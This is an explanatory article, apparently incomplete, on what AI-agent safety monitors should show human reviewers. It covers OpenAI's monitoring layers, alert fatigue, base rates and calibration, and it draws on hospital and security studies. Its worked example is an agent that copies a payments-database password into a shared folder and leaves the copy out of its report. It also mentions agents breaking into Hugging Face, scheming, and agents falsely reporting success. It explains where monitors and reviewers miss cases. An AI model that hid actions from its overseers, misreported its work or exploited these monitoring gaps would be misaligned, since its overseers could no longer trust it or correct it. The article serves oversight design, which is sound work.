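# What a safety monitor should show a human reviewer to support its alarm

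## How a monitor's alarm reaches a human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls other software, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Companies that run many agents therefore use a monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags suspected misbehaviour. Each flag goes as an alarm to a human reviewer, who decides whether the alarm is right and what to do next.

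OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 overview, lists monitoring alongside alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend), sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment) and safeguards that block. Unlike a block, an alarm has to be judged by somebody, and that judgement depends heavily on the display, meaning everything the reviewer sees about the alarm and the order in which it appears. Hospitals face the same design problem with bedside alarms and diagnostic software, as do security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders.

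### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding agents run 200,000 sessions a day, where a session is one piece of work from the first instruction to the agent's last action. In 20 of those sessions, an agent does something seriously wrong. The base rate, which is the share of sessions that contain real misbehaviour, is then one in 10,000. No team could read every session to find those 20.

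In one session, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in payment software. The test fails because it cannot reach a database. The agent finds the database password in a settings file, copies it into a new file in an unrelated shared folder, and reruns the test. It reports that the test now passes but doesn't mention the copy. The password is a credential, a secret that gives its holder access to a system, and anyone who can read the shared folder now has it. The agent may have been leaving itself a way back in, or it may have forgotten to delete the copy, as a hurried programmer might.

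The company's software has recorded the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, every command and every result. The monitor processes this record and gives the session a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious. The company has set a threshold of 0.80, so the session becomes an alarm. If it had scored 0.79, nobody would have reviewed it. A lower threshold would catch more of the 20 bad sessions but would also produce more false alarms, which are alarms on acceptable behaviour, and frequent false alarms make people less ready to respond. The score ranks this session's suspiciousness relative to others. Turning it into a probability takes further work, so 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance that the agent misbehaved.

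The reviewer who opens the alarm has to decide whether the agent really misbehaved and what to do next: close the case, ask the developer, change the password, suspend the agent, or call in the security team. The password has probably been in the shared folder for a while by then, because many monitors work asynchronously, running alongside the agent but with a delay. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, warns that an action may already be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. Even an alarm that reaches a person may not get a timely response. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe an automated security flag that led an OpenAI team to evidence of unsanctioned agent activity on 27 June 2026, two weeks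 before agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What an alarm can carry

An alarm can be only a notice that a session scored too high, or it can include much more information. A designer can choose from seven kinds of content, shown here with examples from the credential session.

| Part | What it is | In the credential session |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The kind of misbehaviour suspected | "Mishandled secret" |
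| Confidence | How likely the monitor says the alarm is to be right | A percentage, or a word such as "likely" |
| Severity | How bad the behaviour would be if the alarm is right | "High": the password opens the payments database |
| Evidence | Recorded actions, outputs and quotations that the reviewer can check directly | The copy command, the new file's location, the developer's request |
| Explanation | The monitor's own written account of why it raised the alarm | A paragraph arguing that the task did not need the copy |
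| History | Earlier alarms of the same kind or on the same agent, and how reviewers decided them | Two alarms this month, both dismissed |
| Recommended action | What the monitor proposes that the reviewer do | "Change the password and ask the developer" |

Confidence and severity vary independently. A monitor can assign a high probability to a trivial breach or a low probability to a disastrous one, and a reviewer who sees only a single "risk score" that blends the two can't tell these cases apart. In the credential session, severity is fairly easy to judge because everybody knows what the password opens, but confidence depends on whether the agent had any good reason to make the copy, which is less clear.

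A reviewer can easily confuse evidence with explanation, especially when a monitor mixes quotations into its own prose. The copy command is evidence, because the reviewer can find it in the record and confirm that it ran. "The agent concealed the copy from the developer" is explanation, though it reads like a fact. The reviewer can confirm only that the agent's final message does not mention the copy, and concealment is one interpretation of that omission.

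The agent's alarm history can also mislead a reviewer. If two earlier alarms were dismissed, the monitor may be wrongly flagging this agent's ordinary work, or the two earlier reviewers may have missed a pattern. If they missed one, showing their decisions makes a third reviewer more likely to miss it too.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a GPT-5.4 monitor that watches the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor assigns each interaction a category and a severity. An alarm starts with these two labels. The severity also determines how soon a person is alerted, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

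OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, or full session records, over five months, IT Brief UK reports. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and grave cases such as coherent scheming, roughly an agent's sustained pursuit of a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alarms, many of them during red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. The alarms went to members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team for review.

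A thousand alarms in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for people to review each one properly. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised a moderate alarm about once in 30,000 trajectories. The invented company's 200,000 sessions a day also come to 30 million in five months, so its traffic is realistic. Its 20 serious cases a day are a much more pessimistic assumption, because they add up to 3,000 over the same period, compared with the monitor's thousand alarms.

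In the same disclosure, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Employees report what they happen to see, so the match with their reports shows that the monitor catches conspicuous cases, but it gives no estimate of how many less obvious ones both missed. The figure of 1,000 is a count of alarms and doesn't show what share of them were correct (the positive predictive value).

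By October 2026, OpenAI had described a stack of monitors in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The stack has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human response, and is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. The type of tool used in each layer largely determines what the layer can pass on, though OpenAI's own hand-overs may differ in detail from the outline here.

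Layer 0 consists of activation probes. While producing text, a language model computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise some kind of content or behaviour from those numbers. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, as the research digest *AI safety at the frontier* notes in an account of probes against misuse. It is therefore practical to run probes all the time. The essay *Rogue AI agents* describes OpenAI's probes as inspecting the model's internal activity at every token and escalating whatever looks concerning. A probe outputs a number attached to a place in the text, which shows the next layer where to look but doesn't give a reason that a person could check.

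Layer 1 is a language model that OpenAI calls a model-based reviewer. Such a model can read the session as text, so this is the first layer that can supply the readable parts of an alarm: a category, a severity, a quotation and a paragraph of explanation. The March 2026 monitor already did some of this.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent, so it can find and pass on evidence that the session's own record does not contain. In the credential session, it could open the shared folder, list the people who have access to it and check whether the test needed the copied file at all. Layer 3, automated investigation, could widen the inquiry, for instance by searching other sessions for the same password, and give the human responders more detailed findings along with the flag.

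By the time an alarm reaches a human reviewer, it has up to four automated judgements behind it. Much of the investigative work is already done, but a suspicion can be stated more firmly as it passes from layer to layer, even without new evidence. If the display reads "confirmed by investigation", the reviewer cannot tell whether layer 2 found something new in the shared folder or restated layer 1's reading of the session in firmer words. Marking which layer contributed each finding would let the reviewer tell. The reviewer does not see sessions that a lower layer let pass.

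Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published an account comparable to OpenAI's of how an alarm about its own agents reaches a person. *Rogue AI agents* mentions Anthropic's separate safety classifiers for its frontier models. Much of the published work on classifiers and probes, including the work that *AI safety at the frontier* covers, concerns misuse, where a user seeks forbidden help from a model. Those designs only partly carry over to monitoring agents. While a reviewer of a misuse alarm mainly needs to see what the user asked for and got, a reviewer of an agent alarm has to compare what the agent did with what somebody told it to do, so the evidence should include the original instruction.

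### The alarm that OpenAI's customers receive

Outside OpenAI, a reviewer has much less information. Other companies build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), and OpenAI monitors part of that traffic. The monitor checks whether an agent is properly interpreting its user's instructions when the consequences matter, such as when it reads or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It is meant to cover cases like a copied database password.

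The alarm arrives in two steps. OpenAI first sends a webhook, an automatic message to a web address that the customer has set up. Apart from housekeeping fields such as the time, it contains only an ID number for the alarm. The customer's software then uses that ID, and a key with the right permission, to fetch the details:

- an error type
- a "reason"
- the ID numbers of the request and the response concerned
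- a true-or-false field, "request_paused".

The "reason" field is the closest to an explanation, but OpenAI describes it as "a category description, not a transcript or full investigation report". It can also be empty, including on requests under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who do not want OpenAI to keep their data. A value of "true" in the paused field means that OpenAI registered a safety block. It does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anybody reversed what it had done. The guide describes no field for confidence, severity, quoted evidence or history.

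OpenAI can both raise an alarm and stop the conversation for some requests, but can only raise an alarm for others. This monitoring does not cover requests made through its Chat Completions interface.

The customer therefore has to build the display. When a request is stopped, OpenAI advises the customer to send no further actions in the affected conversation, preserve the IDs, tool calls and application records, and show the available information to the user or operator responsible for the task. That person should compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes already made. For the credential session, the operator would start with two ID numbers and, at best, a phrase about sensitive data. If the customer has kept a good record, its software can use the IDs to pull up the copy command within seconds. Otherwise the operator has very little to review, and OpenAI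 warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

According to OpenAI, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, and it does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. An alarm that shows only a category has the advantage of giving no argument that could mislead the operator. But a busy operator may well treat the category itself as the finding.

### How reviewers go wrong

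That mistake is an example of automation bias, which is deferring to an automated verdict against the available evidence. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a false alarm. For example, the reviewer suspends the agent because the monitor flagged the copy, even though the record shows that the developer asked for it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something that the system did not flag. For example, the same agent might switch off a security check twenty steps after copying the password, while the monitor flags only the copy. A reviewer who confirms the copy and closes the case misses the disabled check, despite having judged the alarm correctly.

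Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms as alarms become frequent, repetitive or mostly false. A reviewer who has closed forty false alarms about passwords that day may spend only a few seconds on the next one. Alert fatigue leads reviewers to give the monitor too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. One person can show both in a single shift by skimming the routine alarms and accepting without question any that the display marks "critical".

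Appropriate reliance means following the monitor when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A reviewer's rate of agreement with the monitor is a poor measure of this. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. One reviewer confirms exactly those 30, while another confirms 30 at random, of which about 9 are true and 21 false. Both agree with the monitor 30% of the time, but only the first separates true alarms from false ones.

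### Scoring a reviewer's decisions

Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish those two reviewers, using a set of alarms that the experimenters already know to be true or false. The hit rate, H, is the share of true alarms that the reviewer calls real. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false alarms that the reviewer calls real. Despite its name, F measures the reviewer's errors, not how often the monitor raises false alarms. Appropriate reliance means following the monitor when it is right, which H measures, and overruling it when it is wrong, which 1 − F measures.

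To combine the two rates, the theory first converts each into a z value. Picture the standard bell curve, with its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the peak, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the peak, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Two measures follow:

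d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas come from a simple model of the reviewer. Each alarm raises some level of suspicion. For false alarms, these levels form a bell curve around 0. For true alarms, they form a curve of the same width around a higher point, d′ (read "d-prime"). The reviewer says "this is real" whenever the suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off, k. The share of false alarms above the cut-off gives z(F) = −k, and the share of true alarms above it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′, the distance between the curves, which measures discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells true alarms from false ones. The formula for c simplifies to k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. This is the criterion, or how readily the reviewer says "real" regardless of discrimination. If c is positive, the reviewer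 is reluctant to say "real"; if it is negative, the reviewer is inclined to say it; and if it is zero, the reviewer leans neither way.

Suppose the invented company tries three displays on its reviewers, with these made-up results.

| Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session record only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Record plus a strongly worded summary | 0.85 | 0.38 | 1.34 | −0.37 |
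| Record plus the key commands, quoted | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

The summary and the quoted commands both raise H from 70% to 85%, but the d′ column shows that only the quoted commands help reviewers tell true alarms from false ones, and they help a lot. The summary just makes reviewers readier to say "real". A designer who counted only the true alarms caught would miss this difference. A shift in c is not always a fault, because a company that fears a leaked payments database far more than a wasted hour may want its reviewers to lean towards "real". But it can get that lean more easily by instructing them, and it should not mistake the lean for better judgement.

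If a reviewer confirms every true alarm, H is exactly 1 and its z is infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly before they calculate, commonly by adding half a case to each. H also covers only the bad sessions that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 15 of the day's 20 bad sessions, a reviewer can judge every alarm correctly and still never see the other five.

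## Deciding how many alarms a reviewer gets

Raising the monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases of misbehaviour. When misbehaviour is rare, the monitor raises many more false alarms for each case it catches than you would expect from its accuracy.

### Why most alarms about rare misbehaviour are false

Suppose the invented company's monitor flags 90% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaves and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. It catches 18 of the day's 20 bad sessions, but it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,980 acceptable ones. Reviewers therefore get some 2,018 alarms a day, of which 18 are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. Reviewing them at 12 minutes each takes about 404 hours, which is a day's work for 50 people and more than 22 hours for each bad session caught.

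The same calculation works for any monitor. Let b be the base rate, h the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, and f the share of acceptable sessions that it flags by mistake. Then

positive predictive value = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

The numerator counts the bad sessions flagged, and the denominator counts all sessions flagged. When b is tiny, the term with f makes up nearly all of the denominator, so catching all 20 bad sessions would raise the positive predictive value only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag at most about one in 11,000 acceptable sessions.

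Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson formalised for security alerts, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts logged by a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open, so other organisations will have different figures, but even if the rate were a hundred times higher, 99 in 100 alerts would not belong to a successful attack.

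The positive predictive value depends on the base rate, so a figure from one setting can mislead in another. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports on a lightweight detector for AI agents that claim success on tasks they have failed. When the detector flags 10% of runs, it catches 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags are right. Those figures imply that roughly 7% of the runs contained a false success. If a detector with the same error rates were used for something that happens once in 10,000 sessions, only about one flag in 750 would be right.

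### Overload and desensitisation

Long queues of mostly false alarms take up reviewers' time and may also cause alert fatigue, which has two main possible explanations. The first is cognitive overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss important ones. This would be a reason to cut uninformative alerts. The second is desensitisation, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it too often. This would be a reason to withdraw old alerts or change how they look.

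In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitisation in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians who received more alerts per visit, or more repeats, with clinicians who received fewer. To test for desensitisation, they followed newly introduced reminders month by month to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined.

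The results supported overload as the explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder, for the same patient, in the same year). The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the pattern. Drug warnings showed a similar but weaker pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

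This study compared clinicians without assigning them more or fewer reminders. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each extra warning, which fits the overload account poorly. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients explains this result. That is plausible, but an unmeasured difference could equally explain part of the 30%.

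The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Response peaked early and then declined for one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, but many patients would already have had the vaccine by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out a slow loss of attention. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

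A larger study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), also found a change over time. It followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for the first 18 months of a new record system, which showed drug warnings as a line beneath the prescription and never interrupted the doctor. Of 2.7 million warnings, the doctors overrode 61.9%, meaning they went ahead without making the change the warning called for. The upward trend in overrides steepened at about month 12. The average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and it rose most among doctors who received the most warnings. Desensitisation would explain this, but so would overload, because the rate of warnings also increased after the first year.

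The evidence is strongest on repeated alarms and on the number of alarms that arrive together. There is less support for the idea that changing how an alarm looks every few months would restore reviewers' attention.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Most hospital studies measure how often clinicians override alarms. The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, so it is just as poor a measure of judgement. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 2,000 of the company's 2,018 daily alarms, an override rate of 99.1%, while one who dismissed every alarm unread would have a rate of 100%. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention, though people often assume it does.

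To interpret an override rate, someone has to check whether the overrides were justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians compared the overrides with patients' charts and clinical guidelines. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert.

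An override rate alone doesn't show whether people were right to dismiss the alerts. In one study in the review, hospital doctors overrode 83% of drug-allergy alerts, and 96.5% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Most of the kidney alerts they dismissed deserved a response, even though the two override rates were similar.

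Wrongly overriding an alert can harm patients. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues include, assessors counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found override rates of around 90% for allergy alerts, but the only study they located that tracked outcomes found few injuries from those overrides. They blame the high override rates on the alerts, many of which warn about a whole class of related drugs when the patient has reacted to only one.

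Even the assessments of appropriateness are somewhat generous. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for an override, and assessors often accepted it. Poly and colleagues point out, however, that nobody had confirmed that the doctors went on to monitor the patient.

To demonstrate fatigue, a company would need to show that its reviewers get worse at judging alarms as the alarms pile up. Ndichu and colleagues define one such measure as the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some later point. There is some evidence of this more direct kind from hospitals. Ancker and colleagues describe a chart review in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only predictor they found was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

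### Do false alarms harm security work?

Two studies that asked security practitioners about false positives got opposite answers. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers at security operations centres, and 15 said false positives were not a major issue. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst among the 21 people the researchers later interviewed.

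Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false positive. People interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished a tool's mistakes from what one of them called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects activity that has a legitimate explanation. One manager described a rule that fires whenever a computer runs an outdated version of Java. The rule is always right, but many companies knowingly run outdated Java, so it produces a large number of alerts that nobody will act on. An analyst who counts only a tool's mistakes as false positives can honestly report few of them while closing hundreds of alerts a day. The distinction seems to matter in practice, since Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts in the Illinois records as benign triggers and at least another 27% as real attacks that had failed.

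Tuning may explain some of the rest. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed adjusted their tools by hand to suppress false positives, so they may have been describing a queue they had already cleaned up. Both groups of interviewees were small, and the researchers recruited many of them through existing contacts. More importantly, neither team measured whether analysts made worse decisions when they got more false alarms. The interviews show that analysts spend a great deal of time dismissing alerts, but not how many real attacks they miss as a result.

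Distinguishing mistakes from benign triggers is useful for monitoring agents because the two need different fixes, even though either kind of false alarm takes the reviewer the same 12 minutes. If the monitor reports a password copy that never happened, it misread the record and needs to be more accurate. If the agent did copy the password because the developer asked it to, the monitor read the commands correctly but lacked context. Giving the monitor the developer's instructions might prevent that false alarm, but better detection of password copying would not.

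### How people miss rare targets

A long run of false alarms can affect a reviewer's judgement even without fatigue. Psychologists have found that when people search for something rare, they miss it more often and stop looking sooner if they see nothing. This prevalence effect appears among students in laboratories, among trained airport screeners and in breast-cancer screening. Researchers generally explain it as a shift in the criterion, meaning that people who expect the answer to be "no" demand more evidence before they say "yes".

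Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students practised with feedback, learned before each block what share of the images would be cancerous, and then worked without feedback. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

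Taking a majority vote among several people made the results slightly worse. If each of three reviewers independently recognises a true alarm with probability p, at least two of them do so with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At the students' average of 48.9%, a majority of three would recognise a true alarm 48.4% of the time. A company that wants several opinions would do better to investigate further if any one reviewer calls the alarm real. With three independent reviewers, that rule would catch about 87% of true alarms, but it would also send more false ones to investigation. The real gain would be smaller, because people who work through the same queue tend to make the same mistakes.

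Epping's team also tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and compete for rewards. The platform mixes unlabelled images with test images that have known answers, and gives people feedback on the test images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells in the test images between 20% and 50%. People whose test images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A company could copy the first remedy by mixing solved cases into the queue, half of them real problems, and telling reviewers the answer straight after each decision. It should expect reviewers to confirm some extra false alarms, since balanced feedback makes people readier to say "yes" in general.

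A different experiment found errors in the opposite direction. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that decide easy cases automatically and pass the hard ones to a person. In the experiment, 226 people each looked at 150 galaxy images that such a system had passed on, and judged whether each galaxy was smooth. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy did worse on that type, whichever it was, than people who saw an even mix. In a queue of alarms, the equivalent error would be calling an acceptable session misbehaviour.

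Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who become suspicious when a multiple-choice test has the same correct answer many times in a row, and start changing correct answers. This explanation is tentative because it came from exploratory analysis. If they are right, telling reviewers roughly what share of alarms is real should help, because they would then expect long runs of false alarms. It would not eliminate the prevalence effect, since the students in the blood-cell experiments knew the proportions and still missed half of the cancerous cells.

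### Raising the threshold or adding a second check

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to raise the threshold. The bell-curve model that describes reviewers can also describe a monitor's scores. On that model, a monitor that flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of acceptable ones has a d′ of about 3.6. If the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.05% of acceptable sessions, the monitor will catch about 62% of the bad ones.

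The alternative is to have a second system examine each flagged session and discard those that look acceptable. OpenAI's layered monitors follow this general pattern. Suppose the second system keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Set-up | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share right | Hours of review | Bad sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 404 | 2 |
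| Higher threshold | 12 to 13 | 100 | 11% | 23 | 7 to 8 |
| Second check | 16 | 100 | 14% | 23 | 4 |

Both remedies cut the reviewer's work by about 94%. The second check misses about two more real cases than the monitor alone, and the higher threshold misses five or six more. The second check does better only if it adds information, for example by opening the shared folder to see who can read the copied password. If the second check is another language model reading the same record in much the same way, it will tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes, and more than 5% of the false alarms will still reach the reviewer.

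Losing two real cases may still be worthwhile, because an alarm is no use unless the reviewer recognises it as real. If reviewers recognise half of the 18 true alarms in the long queue, they confirm nine. With the second check, they see about 16 true alarms and will confirm more than nine if they recognise more than about 56% of them. That modest improvement is plausible, because participants in the blood-cell experiments missed a smaller share of cancerous cells when those cells were more common. However, the lowest share of cancerous cells tested was 10%, so the experiments don't directly cover a queue in which fewer than 1% of alarms are real. In one study of AI-agent monitoring, sending people only pre-flagged cases worked better than having them review everything.

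How many false successes a reviewer finds depends on which system flags the runs. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reviewers following a lightweight detector's flags would find four to eight times as many as those following a language model judge's flags, for the same amount of reviewing. When each system flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%.

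An empty queue can also mean that the filter is missing problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that takes orders for food businesses. In one batch of 100 rounds, the automated judge flagged nothing, but people who read all the transcripts confirmed 23 separate defects. Security teams have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks on the Illinois centre with the alert records, and four of those attacks were undetectable from the network alerts.

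A company can look for lost cases by sampling what its filters discard, but this works much better for the second check than for the threshold. In the example, the second check discards about 1,900 alarms a day, of which about two are real. Reviewing a random 25 of these each day would take five hours and should turn up a real case roughly every six weeks. About 198,000 sessions a day never reach the threshold, and two of them are real cases. Reviewing 100 of those each day would take 20 hours and turn up a real case about once in two and a half years. To find out what the threshold misses, the company would have to stage misbehaviour and see whether the monitor flags it. It can also reduce the risk of missing the most serious kinds of misbehaviour by setting lower thresholds for them.

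### Grouping duplicates and retiring bad rules

Grouping reduces the number of decisions without discarding any alarms. In a November 2021 attack on the Illinois centre, an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts. A reviewer who saw these alerts as a single case could investigate the server once.

It makes sense to group repeated alarms about the same matter, because people rarely change their minds about them. When the clinicians in New York overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later repeats for the same patient, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. The first decision may have been right every time, or the clinicians may have stopped reconsidering. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alarm and the system attaches every repeat to the closed case, nobody will get a second chance to notice the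 mistake. It is safer to reopen the case when a repeat contains something new, such as a different file or recipient.

Grouping can also hide an unusual alarm among ordinary ones. Of the roughly 1,100 alerts from the Illinois attack, 1,069 concerned repeated login attempts, and only one concerned a scan from the intruder's own address. A display that summarised the group by its most common alert would leave out the scan. Yang's team found that rare or abnormal patterns of alerts can help identify real attacks, so a grouped alarm should list every type of alert it contains, however rare.

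The company also has to decide how to group alarms. Forty alarms about copied passwords might include 39 from a routine backup job and one from an agent with no reason to touch the file. If the software groups them by category, a reviewer who checks two or three and closes the group will probably miss the agent's alarm. Grouping by agent, task and file would keep that alarm separate, but would leave more groups to review.

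The remaining option is to retire rules that produce little except false alarms. Hospitals have had some success with this. Légat and colleagues describe a hospital that reduced its allergy alerts by dropping those triggered by inactive ingredients. In another study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital withdrew irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The drop is small partly because override rates are insensitive to this kind of improvement. If useful alerts rose from 7 in 100 to 14, the positive predictive value would double, but the override rate of a reviewer who made no mistakes would fall by only seven points.

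Some bad rules are hard to retire because they also catch real attacks. A manager told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells drop tables, probably a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The security team could not switch the rule off without losing protection against real attacks. An exception for only the shop's ordinary sales pages would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also hide a real attack on those pages.

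One manager whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said he could eliminate every false positive if he were willing to miss some real incidents. The risk of missing real incidents is greatest when tired analysts do the tuning themselves. Ndichu and colleagues warn that analysts who face a constant stream of poor alerts fall into habits such as writing blanket suppression rules, which create blind spots. They also found few studies that had tested AI screening tools in working security centres, so a company has little outside evidence about how many real cases a given tool will suppress.

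For that reason, a company should not choose which rules to retire by override rate alone. That method would have treated the kidney-dose alerts, 78% of which were overridden, much like the allergy alerts, at 83%. Before retiring a rule, someone should read a sample of the alarms reviewers dismissed and count how many were real. If most of the dismissals were wrong, as they were for the kidney-dose alerts, the company should keep the rule and find out why reviewers are ignoring it.

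## Showing how confident the monitor is

With the second check in place, the company's reviewers get about 116 alarms a day, of which about 16 are real. They will want to know which alarms are most likely to be among the 16. For the credential session, the display could show:

- no score, as in the alarms OpenAI sends its customers
- the monitor's raw suspicion score, 0.83
- a calibrated probability, such as 15%
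- a labelled band, such as "medium: about 15 in 100 are real".

The raw score is the easiest measure of confidence to supply, but it is also the one most easily misread, because it looks like a probability. As a probability, the score in this example is more than five times too high.

### Turning a score into a probability

A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its alarms are real. For example, about 15 in 100 of the alarms it marks "15%" should be real. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Modern neural networks are often overconfident in this way.

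A score of "8 out of 10" therefore means nothing until someone counts how many past alarms with that score were right. If 12 of 80 were, an 8 means 15%. If 48 of 80 were, it means 60%. The simplest calibration method, binning, is just this count. The company sorts past alarms by score, divides them into groups, and replaces each score with the share of its group that was real. To measure how far off a monitor is, analysts often use the expected calibration error:

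ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |share right in group m − average stated probability in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in group m and n is the total. Nizri and colleagues calibrated a rain-forecasting model with a more flexible method related to binning, and the model's error fell from about nine percentage points to less than one.

Calibration does not make a monitor better at telling good sessions from bad. If 14% of the alarms in the company's queue were correct, a monitor that marked every alarm "14%" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a reviewer sort them.

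The count also depends on past reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers close low-scoring alarms after a glance, they will record some real cases as false, and the next count will make low scores look even safer. Fully investigating a random sample of low-scoring alarms would correct for this. The count must exclude solved cases that the company has mixed into the queue for training, because they would inflate the share of alarms that are real. The figures also go out of date when the rate of misbehaviour changes. If misbehaviour became half as common and nothing else changed, a group of alarms that used to be right 60% of the time would be right about 43% of the time.

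### Reading three bands

Suppose the company divides its 116 daily alarms into three bands, with these invented results. The review time assumes 12 minutes per alarm.

| Band | Alarms a day | Real | Share right | Review time per real case | What a reviewer should infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
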